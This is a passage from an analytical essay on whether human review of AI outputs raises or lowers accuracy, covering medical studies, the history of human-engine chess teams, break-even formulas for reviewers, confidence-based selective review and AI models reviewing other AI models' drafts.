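Another worry is that the experiments are old. They end in June 2023, and most of them tested older kinds of AI that classify or predict, not chatbots. The size of the effect also differed significantly by year of publication. According to epocrates, the *JAMA* article dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear AI advantage, on the grounds that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. By that standard, the article's own main source is also out of date.

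They have a reasonable defence, because although a model's accuracy goes out of date quickly, people's habits in weighing advice may not. *AutoAnalysis* supports this. It covers only generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. Across 54 experiments that had measured the AI alone, the human and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the loss has now appeared with two generations of technology.

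Neither average limits what a better arrangement could achieve. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero. *AutoAnalysis* also links dividing the work to better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They don't share the pessimism of the *JAMA* article. In the 2024 paper, they say that their result doesn't make combining humans and AI a bad idea, and that researchers should look for better ways to do it.

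The *JAMA* authors could reply that patients will get ordinary reviewers working in ordinary ways, not the best arrangement a laboratory might devise. Emanuel comes close to this argument when he tells Southwick that if AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors who correct it become more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The essay also cites the history of chess, the loss of skill in doctors who rely on AI, and algorithm aversion, which was found in about three-quarters of studies on the subject. The physician sign-off that many vendors sell also closely resembles the design that reduced accuracy in the experiments.

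This is a strong reply, and it should worry any hospital that plans to have a doctor sign every AI output and assume the result is safe. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. A hospital that learns its sign-off step lowers accuracy can drop or redesign it, and the experiments don't show which is better. They also provide little evidence about humans on the loop, because hardly any of them tested a person who watches a system and steps in occasionally. Finally, a realistic comparison that uses ordinary reviewers should also use an ordinary AI installation, perhaps a version or two behind and working from incomplete records.

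### The medical evidence, and the AMA's objection

The other support for premise 2 is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics quotes the review as concluding that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the two. This evidence is more relevant to medicine than experiments on hotel reviews, but it supports a weaker claim than premise 2, because a team that doesn't beat the AI may still do as well. In that case, keeping physicians involved may waste their time, but it doesn't harm patients.

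*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises what appears to be the same review, by Liu and colleagues. It reports that teams of clinicians and AI sometimes outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, though less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment also did better than those who worked in sequence with it. This suggests that the value of human review depends on how it is designed, not only on how strong the AI is.

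John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), criticizes the evidence more broadly. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objects that many of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some don't support the authors' thesis. He also points to a February 2026 study in which most people failed to communicate effectively with a language model and so didn't benefit from its knowledge. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly complained that without studies in real-world medicine, the claim of AI's superiority "remains unproven".

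Most of this bears on premise 1. If an AI does well on a case that an expert has written up but badly with a frightened patient who leaves things out, it isn't yet consistently better than physicians, so premise 2 doesn't apply. But simulation could also distort premise 2 by removing errors that a reviewer might have caught. A reader commenting on Prasad's post argued that a curated case is already complete and true, so the physician has no wrong facts to correct. In a clinic, she might notice that the record lists a drug the patient stopped taking years ago.

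Emanuel and Baker-Butler have answered some of this in a reply that Wachter published. In the study of failed communication, which seems to be the one Whyte had in mind, the people typing were passing on somebody else's case, and one of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler say a real patient wouldn't make that mistake. They may be right about that, but patients leave out and misjudge plenty of things about their own illnesses, so the reply weakens the study without showing that the problem isn't real.

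Their better answer is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues, which used 461 real patient visits rather than invented cases. An AI interviewed each patient by online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient. Physicians Practice reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1 percent of cases and the physicians' in 67.1 percent. As with the doctors who had a chatbot, some of the ten-point gap may come from physicians who never read the AI's advice. The study also compared only recommendations, not how patients fared.

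That last limitation is common across the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged human-AI teams on short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### How much of the argument holds

Premise 2 is true of past results. When people have had the final say over an AI that was better than they were, they have usually done worse than the AI would have done alone. A hospital or regulator that requires a physician's approval in order to make a superior AI more accurate therefore needs evidence that its reviewers do so, because we should expect by default that they won't.

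The claim that oversight will harm patients is a forecast. It assumes that AI will consistently outperform physicians on real patients and records, that hospitals won't find a form of review that works, and that higher scores will mean better health. Emanuel also defends it as a forecast, replying to Whyte that it concerns the next four years. Rapid progress in AI makes the first assumption more likely but doesn't directly support the other two.

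A trial could test all three if it followed real patients and included a group in which physicians couldn't overrule the AI. Emanuel says the regulatory, liability and payment rules needed for such work don't yet exist, and without them hospitals will go on comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't.

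## What happened to human-engine teams in chess?

Chess players have had superhuman software for about two decades. For part of that time, a person working with a chess engine (a program that chooses moves) could beat the best engines playing alone, but that advantage has since disappeared. The *JAMA* essay cites this history as evidence against human review, while earlier writers cited the teams' success as a reason to expect that people would stay useful. Judging either claim requires knowing what the humans did, and whether they eventually made no difference to their teams or made them worse.

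### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in which both could consult software and each had an hour per game. Kasparov called the format advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, and León hosted more such events until 2002. Since both players had engines, these matches couldn't show whether a person with an engine was better than the engine alone.

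Freestyle tournaments were a better test, because people could enter alone, with an engine, or as the operator of an engine that played by itself. Eight of them, the PAL/CSS tournaments, took place online between 2005 and 2008. Engines were already stronger than any human, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-engine teams, called "centaurs", consistently took first place. The second event may be an exception, since its winning entry, Zorchamp, was built around the supercomputer Hydra.

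The 2005 tournament became famous because two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won it using three computers. They beat groups of strong grandmasters who had been attracted by the prize money and worked with several computers at once, according to the Kasparov essay excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at getting the machines to analyze positions deeply. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

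One tournament is weak evidence for Kasparov's conclusion. Nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs, so the result can't separate their skill from the benefit of having three machines. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides broader support for part of his conclusion. It compares the same players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, and finds that skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. So the human seemed to matter in these teams, but not mainly as a second chess expert checking the engine's moves.

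### The jobs that software took over

According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* (2013), a centaur player could predict the opening moves of an opponent's program and prepare a trap. During the game, the player could also rule out some moves so that the engine spent its time on better ones, and compare several programs to see where they disagreed.

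Opening preparation was the easiest of these jobs to replace. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes the tools. One database stores the analysis that other players' computers have already done, and another scores opening moves and variations. Until recently, Edwards could win by researching an opening more thoroughly than his opponent, but most of his opponents now have the same tools. The endgame leaves little room for judgment either, because databases called tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces.

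Directing the engine's analysis remained useful for longer. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a bishop move that engines had long rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. He had found that the engines changed their evaluation if he advanced the position four moves and made them analyse a second bishop move, a sacrifice. They then confirmed that he was winning. Edwards contributed the idea and the engine checked it, whereas a doctor who signs off an AI's diagnosis is checking the AI's idea.

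He places that game in the period before neural-network engines and says everything has changed since. Engines such as Leela use a trained network to help decide which lines to search more deeply, so they do some of the work that humans used to do in guiding the search. Edwards thinks the main hope left for people is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried it in the world championship final that began in 2020. It took him 37 moves to induce his opponent to advance one pawn, and his plan then needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50 such moves, and the game was drawn.

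Software has also taken over the job of choosing between engines. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human often just decided which program to follow when programs disagreed, without adding any chess judgment. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated something similar. They trained variants of the chess program AlphaZero to play in different styles and combined them into a team that picks the most promising of their ideas. The team was 50 Elo rating points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to scoring about 57 percent against it. Combining different players can evidently still improve results even when none of them is human.

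### Regan's comparison

Tournament wins depend partly on luck and hardware, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a strong engine released in August 2013, to analyse games that centaurs and engines had played years earlier. He scored each performance, meaning the games of one team or engine in one event or batch of games, on three measures:

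- how often its moves matched Stockfish's first choice
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse its moves were than Stockfish's choice by Stockfish's own evaluation
- the same error, scaled to allow for the fact that players give away more when one side is already ahead

He compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. When he ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's moves, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But on both measures of average error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

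Regan traces the weaker result on error to one set of engine games, long test matches run by a group called CEGT, in which the engines made smaller errors than engines did in other events. Those engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. Some of the apparent advantage of engines playing alone may therefore come from slower play.

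Regan gives several caveats. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, so it must have misjudged some moves that were better than its own. He argues that it can still detect differences in overall quality, just as a net can show which of two bodies of water contains more particles even though most slip through. An earlier version of his study used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have made their moves look better than they were, so he repeated the study with Stockfish, of which only an ancestor existed when those games were played.

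A more basic problem is that Regan compared centaurs with engines in general, not with the engines each centaur was using. A team that ran three programs on fast hardware might have scored just as well if a simple rule had chosen among them. The study is good evidence that centaurs played very well from 2005 to 2008, but weaker evidence that their human members were the reason.

### When the advantage disappeared

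People differ by several years on when human-engine teams, known as centaurs, lost their advantage over engines alone. Business Insider reported that centaurs had a clear advantage in 2008, in games of about 90 minutes, and reported Cowen's view in 2013 that engines alone had overtaken them or soon would. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best computers. In a freestyle tournament that year, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. This fits with the advantage having ended, but it is one event, and the entrants may not have had equal hardware. After the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008, there were too few comparable tournaments to establish when centaurs lost their advantage.

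Correspondence chess provides a longer series of results. The table shows how often games were drawn in some of the world championship finals. The last row is from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and the other figures are from the records of the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA).

| Final | Years | Draws | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 49 of 132 | 37% |
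| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 116 of 136 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

Even the last two rows overstate how often a player won on merit. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 116 were draws. Edwards took that title on a tie-break with two wins, one of which he says came from his opponent's clerical error. In the 33rd final, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players credited with those wins had drawn all their other games and shared the title.

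By about 2017, differences in skill between the people in these finals almost never decided a game. The change was gradual and began well before neural-network engines arrived.

Edwards doesn't think the humans are now idle. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says that the best correspondence players don't let their computers choose the moves, and he challenges anyone who thinks they could draw against such players with Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. The challenge is fair because everyone in these finals is a person using engines, so the draw rate can't show how an engine would do alone.

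But his own account makes it hard to give the humans much credit. He has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He also reports that Russian players, cut off from high-performance computing by sanctions, finished near the bottom of a major team event, and he thinks the lack of hardware was the main reason. If results depend that heavily on computers, beating an opponent with a laptop wouldn't show that human judgment made the difference. A fair version of his test would give the same servers to a champion and to someone who always plays the engine's first choice.

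### No help, or harm?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), makes the strongest negative claim. He says the era of centaurs, or human-engine teams, lasted barely a decade in chess, and that it should have been obvious the centaur would become "a net liability". He gives centaurs a year at best in the board game Go. He cites no match results showing that adding a human made an engine play worse, and there are none in the chess record either.

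Draws are an insensitive measure of the human's contribution. A player can usually make some second-best moves before the position is lost, so a human who slightly improved the engine's play and one who slightly damaged it could both draw every game. Correspondence players also have days to think and can play the engine's move whenever they have nothing better, which should keep them from doing much harm. A human who often overrode the engine in a fast game could easily be a liability, but the correspondence results don't test that.

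Organisers could make the measure more sensitive by starting games from unbalanced positions, in which one side is closer to losing. A participant in Uski's forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*, says the correspondence federation has begun a tournament with set openings like those used in engine contests. If engines could enter alone on equal hardware, such a tournament might show whether the human still helps, hurts or makes no difference.

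Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study why it gets harder for the weaker partner to help. Maia, a network trained to imitate strong amateur players, stood in for the human. They paired it with versions of Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

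When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 percent and Leela alone 35 percent. A manager that chose between them at random scored somewhere in between, as expected. A strong chess engine acting as manager raised the score to about 50 percent. A manager trained only on which partner's choices led to better results scored 54 percent, even though it was not given the suggested moves. It had learned which partner to rely on in which positions, and this helped more than the engine's much greater skill at chess.

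Next, Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both managers still beat Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the more unequal ones. However, a manager that could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent made considerable gains even in very unequal teams, by taking Maia's advice only rarely. Maia's useful suggestions were few but important, and the ordinary managers couldn't pick them out.

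No real human took part in the simulation, and no real team could use a manager that simulates its opponent's replies. But the simulation offers a plausible explanation of how human-engine teams could lose their advantage even if humans could still help in principle. As the engine improves, the positions where human help would be useful become rarer and harder to recognise. The chess record supports the claim that the human now adds nothing measurable in top-level play. That is enough to question whether the human's time and salary are justified, but it doesn't show that the human makes the team worse.

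### How far chess is a guide

One reader of avturchin's post objected that lessons from games like chess, where the options are limited and all the information is visible, don't extend to the whole range of human work. Chess does differ from much professional work. Both partners in a centaur see the whole board, whereas a doctor may learn something from a patient that isn't in the record. Laws and medical guidelines change, unlike the rules of chess. Players agree on who won as soon as the game ends, while doctors may disagree for years about whether a treatment was the right one. Leela could also practise by playing millions of games against itself, but a medical AI can't practise on millions of real patients.

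Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had encouraged people to generalise from chess to work in general when they liked the conclusion. Many others did the same. Silberzahn (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told business readers to expect competition from "a human who works better with a machine than you do", when centaurs had probably already lost their advantage in chess. People who used the centaurs' success to argue that humans would stay useful can't dismiss the end of that success on the grounds that chess is only a game.

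This argument succeeds as a charge of inconsistency against people who relied on chess. It doesn't apply to anyone who didn't, and it doesn't show that medicine or law will follow the same course. It's also a little unfair to Cowen, who by 2013 was already reporting that the advantage of human-engine teams was fading and asking what humans could still contribute.

Most differences between chess and professional work suggest that people could stay useful for longer than they did in chess, because the AI lacks information or has fewer chances to learn. But reliable results and endless practice also helped the human players in human-engine teams. A player who overrode an engine could see how the game turned out, replay the position and learn when the engine's advice was weak. A doctor who overrides an AI often never finds out which of them was right, so she may have more trouble than a chess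 player did learning when to step in.

Software engineering is closer to chess in this respect, since a programmer can run code and see whether it passes its tests. According to Carried Away's *Nothing to Check*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that software is already in its "centaur phase" and that the phase "may be very brief". Even if he is right, the phase may not be as short in a clinic, where mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

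## At what error rate does review stop paying?

The doctors who consulted chatbots and the chess players who steered engines could correct a machine's mistakes, but they could also override its right answers with wrong ones. Whether a reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils depends on three rates. AI accuracy (A) is the share of cases that the AI alone gets right. The catch rate (d) is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with right ones. The false override rate (f) is the share of the AI's right answers that she replaces with wrong ones.

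### The break-even point

After review, a right answer is either one that the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, or one that the AI got wrong and she fixed:

accuracy after review = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)d

Subtracting A gives the change that review makes, (1 − A)d − Af. Review therefore raises accuracy only if the errors she fixes, (1 − A)d, outnumber the right answers she spoils, Af. Rearranging gives:

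d / f > A / (1 − A)

A hypothetical reviewer catches 40 percent of the AI's errors and overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. The table shows the effect of her review on 10,000 cases.

| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review | d/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 84% | 4 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 89.5% | 9 |
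| 99% | 100 | 40 | 495 | 94.45% | 99 |

Her skill is the same in every row, with a ratio of d to f of 8. Her review raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is 80 percent accurate, but lowers it by half a point at 90 percent and by 4.55 points at 99 percent. She breaks even when A equals d / (d + f), which for her is 88.9 percent, so her review reduces accuracy once the AI's error rate falls below about 11 percent.

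When AI is highly accurate, the false override rate matters far more than the catch rate. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of its errors improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about one right answer in 250. Even a reviewer who catches every error would have to spoil fewer than about one in 99. If AI were right 99.9 percent of the time, as Emanuel imagines, the catch rate would have to be more than 999 times the false override rate.

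The formula also covers a reviewer who ignores the AI and answers every case herself. If she is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right, then d is 0.80 and f is 0.20. She improves on the AI only if its accuracy is below 80 percent.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a similar condition by a different method. They sort each case by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, the pair beats the AI only if "corrective overriding", where a person who was right rejects a wrong AI output, happens more often than "detrimental overriding", where a person who was wrong rejects a right one. If the AI is more accurate than the person, beating the AI is enough for complementarity.

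The framework covers yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Most diagnoses and drafts have more than two possibilities. A doctor may correctly sense that the AI's diagnosis is wrong but replace it with another wrong one, which does not increase d.

### When some errors matter more than others

In the thyroid example, a missed cancer counted for more than a false alarm, and the formula can include such weights. Suppose a missed error does 20 units of harm and a false override does 1. With the AI at 99 percent accuracy, the same reviewer prevents 0.01 × 0.40 × 20 = 0.080 units of harm per case and adds 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. She lowers expected harm even though she lowers accuracy by 4.55 percentage points.

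If a missed error is w times as harmful as a false override, review lowers harm when d/f exceeds A / (w(1 − A)). At 99 percent accuracy, a weight of 20 lowers the required ratio from 99 to about 5, and her ratio of 8 exceeds that. Her review would break even at a weight of about 12.

The comparison so far leaves out the cost of review. The net benefit is 0.0305 units per case, so if a false override does $1,000 of harm, each check has to cost less than $30.50 to be worthwhile. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) found in computer simulations that combining people with a machine could leave an organisation worse off than using either alone, when the performance gain didn't cover the expense.

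Screening and drafting can call for different answers because the harm of missing an AI error may differ from the harm of changing something the AI got right. Suppose a clinic uses AI to decide which scans need no follow-up, and the AI is right about 99 percent of the scans it clears. Clearing a cancer could easily be 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary second scan, so a reviewer is worth having if her review costs little enough. A law office might use an equally accurate AI to draft routine letters. If a wrong sentence does the same damage whoever wrote it, a reviewer there does more harm than good. But plenty of drafting resembles screening, since leaving an invented precedent in a court filing is probably much worse than deleting a real one.

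The rates also have to match the kind of output under review, because the tool's average accuracy can't show which outputs are worth checking. Cancer is rare in screening, so perhaps only one in ten scans that the AI flags really shows it. For each flagged scan, the reviewer prevents 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 units of harm by dismissing false alarms and adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.10 by dismissing real cancers, so her review prevents much more harm than it causes. If the AI is right about 99.9 percent of the scans it clears, reviewing those prevents 0.008 units of harm per scan and adds about 0.05, so it does more harm than good even with the heavy weight on missed cancers. On these numbers, a clinic would have a doctor check the flagged scans but not the cleared ones.

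### A rule for a single case

Many AI systems attach a confidence to each output, which makes it possible to decide case by case. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 matters more than misspelling a word in a footnote. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of review and r the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the field has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper only if:

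q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a misread payment field costs a bank $1,000, a check costs $20 and reviewers leave 1 percent of fields wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.02, so the bank should review payment fields that are less than 97 percent likely to be right. For a field where an error costs $100, the threshold falls to 79 percent. Where an error costs only $20, the threshold is negative, so review doesn't pay however likely the field is to be wrong. A single confidence cut-off for a whole document is therefore wrong for most of its fields.

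The rule is the break-even formula with a price on it. A field is wrong after review if the reviewer missed an error or introduced one, so r = (1 − q)(1 − d) + qf. Putting that into the rule gives:

(1 − q)d − qf > c/L

The left side is the earlier expression for the gain in accuracy, with one case's q in place of the average A. If review is free, the two conditions are identical.

The error rate after review, r, depends on how accurate the AI was to begin with. The hypothetical reviewer leaves 16 percent of cases wrong when the AI is 80 percent accurate and 5.55 percent wrong when it is 99 percent accurate. Suppose a bank measured 5.55 percent on its easy fields and treated r as constant. If her time were free, the bank would send her every field where the AI is less than about 94 percent accurate. Those would include fields where the AI is 92 percent accurate, and there she would introduce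 more errors than she fixed. Lonkar, whose paper is theoretical and includes no data, notes that a working version of the rule may need to allow for errors that reviewers introduce.

It does describe what an organisation would have to record: errors that reviewers corrected, errors they accepted, correct outputs they changed for no good reason, and ambiguous cases they passed on. The first three are enough to estimate d and f, provided someone also checks a sample of the outputs reviewers approved.

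### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Selective review can raise accuracy even when reviewing every case lowers it. Suppose the AI that is 90 percent accurate, where full review lowers accuracy by half a point, is 97.5 percent accurate on the 80 cases in every 100 where it is most confident and 60 percent accurate on the other 20. The reviewer would lose about 3.1 right answers on the confident cases and gain 2.6 on the doubtful ones. If she reviews only the doubtful cases, accuracy rises from 90 to 92.6 percent with one-fifth of the work.

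*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. An AI fact-checker built on GPT-4o gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers first measured how often participants were right when shown each probability. If the AI's probabilities are reliable, someone who simply follows an AI that is 95 percent confident will be right 95 percent of the time. When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than that. They weighed the AI's information about right but gave too much weight to their own.

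The researchers used these measurements to work out the best policy, which was to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and send people the uncertain ones along with its probability. They then ran a second experiment comparing five policies, and their predictions of each policy's accuracy were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best policy beat full automation, so people still added value. That value came from dividing the cases between people and AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made a negligible difference, presumably because an uncertain prediction carries little information.

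Agarwal and colleagues found that when the rules require a person to decide every case, people did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

In an August 2026 update, the researchers used the same measurements of human accuracy to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers didn't test the newer model with new participants. The original participants were also laypeople, so professional fact-checkers might remain useful for longer.

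Selective review also depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would take over, and the other half to test whether at least 76 percent of final verdicts would be right.

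GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent, but to meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its errors. When one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was almost unrelated to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

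Small differences between systems at a single reliability target shouldn't carry much weight, because a system that reports coarse confidence levels may have to exceed the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold exceeded the target by about 11 points.

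A larger reservation is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90 percent of the cases sent to them right, which would make them far more accurate than any of the 16 systems. That assumption builds in the benefit of review, so the study can't show whether a person should check an AI that is the better judge. The researchers also report the clinician accuracy below which each arrangement failed, which was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4. A hospital could test its own staff against these figures, using the difficult cases they would actually receive.

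### A second AI as the reviewer

The formulas also apply to an AI reviewer, which has its own d, f and c. Its c is usually much lower than a human's. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check short financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures from companies' quarterly filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours.

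A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and an escaped error wasted 600. If the check catches every error and spoils nothing, it saves time when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5 percent. This is Lonkar's rule with r at zero. If the reviewer had instead caught 40 percent of errors and spoiled 5 percent of correct briefs, with each spoiled brief also wasting 600 minutes, the break-even error rate would be about 21 percent. If a full check took 3 minutes, the flawless reviewer would break even at 0.5 percent, so quicker review can be worthwhile at error rates too low to justify a professional's time.

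The AI reviewer checked about as much as the arithmetic would justify. When told truthfully that 2 percent of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the drafts. At 5 percent it checked every line in 54 percent of drafts, and at 10 percent or more it checked every line of every draft.

The reviewer was also easy to mislead. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30 percent, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Instructing it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In these trials, the reviewer fixed a wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. It missed errors because it didn't look up those lines, so its catch rate depended on what someone had told it about the drafter.

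Lijo also compared a cheaper drafter plus a reviewer with a stronger model working alone. Neither let an error through. The reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and changed nothing, and the pair cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model and took 3.2 times as long. The reviewer spoiled none of the 20 drafts, which is encouraging, but a reviewer with an f of 5 percent would also have a better than one-in-three chance of spoiling none. The study used one reviewer model, one easily checked task and no people, so it doesn't show whether an AI or a professional makes the better reviewer.

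The main worry about an AI reviewer is that it may share the drafter's blind spots, which would lower d on exactly the errors that matter. Using several AI agents doesn't guarantee that one will catch another's mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the mistake was already in the record before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues think an independent AI judge assigned to read such evidence could catch many of these mistakes. They base this on logs of past runs, which an AI model annotated, and haven't tested such a judge.

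### What the formulas assume

The worked example holds d at 0.40 and f at 0.05 while the AI improves from 80 to 99 percent, but with real reviewers both may change. A better AI probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, leaving ones that are harder to spot, and people may also look less carefully as errors become rare. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can make people less willing to correct the AI.

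Greater trust could also reduce false overrides, which would help. If the reviewer becomes ten times less likely to override anything, d falls to 0.04 and f to 0.005. When the AI is 99 percent accurate, her review then lowers accuracy by less than half a point instead of 4.55 points. But it still lowers accuracy, because the ratio of d to f is still 8, and the organisation still pays for her time. To make review worthwhile, she has to get better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, and how well reviewers can do this has to be measured.

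The other assumption is that cases are independent, which matters when someone tries to establish that an AI is accurate enough to go unchecked. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below Lijo's 4.5 percent, an organisation needs about 67 audited drafts in a row without an error. For a limit of 0.1 percent, Lonkar puts the number at about 3,000. Both figures are valid only if the cases are independent. Thousands of invoices from one supplier may all use the same template, in which case a perfect record on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the next supplier's invoices.

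When errors are dependent, catching one can also save more than the single case the formulas count. If an AI misreads a new tax form in the same way for 10,000 customers, a reviewer who notices once can save nearly all of them if she can halt the system, but only one if she can just correct the form in front of her.

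## Can reviewers tell which AI answers are wrong?

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results, but only if she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't and acts on it in the right cases.

A doctor can know something the AI doesn't even if she is wrong more often overall. Among scans to which an AI gives a 30 percent chance of cancer, if the ones that worry her turn out to be cancer more often than the ones that don't, her opinion adds information to the AI's. She may have private information, meaning facts the AI never received, such as a past operation, or she may notice different things in the same scan. Acting on this knowledge in the right cases is harder than having it. Knowing about one patient's operation doesn't help if she mostly overrules the AI on other patients.

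### When people and the AI fail on the same questions

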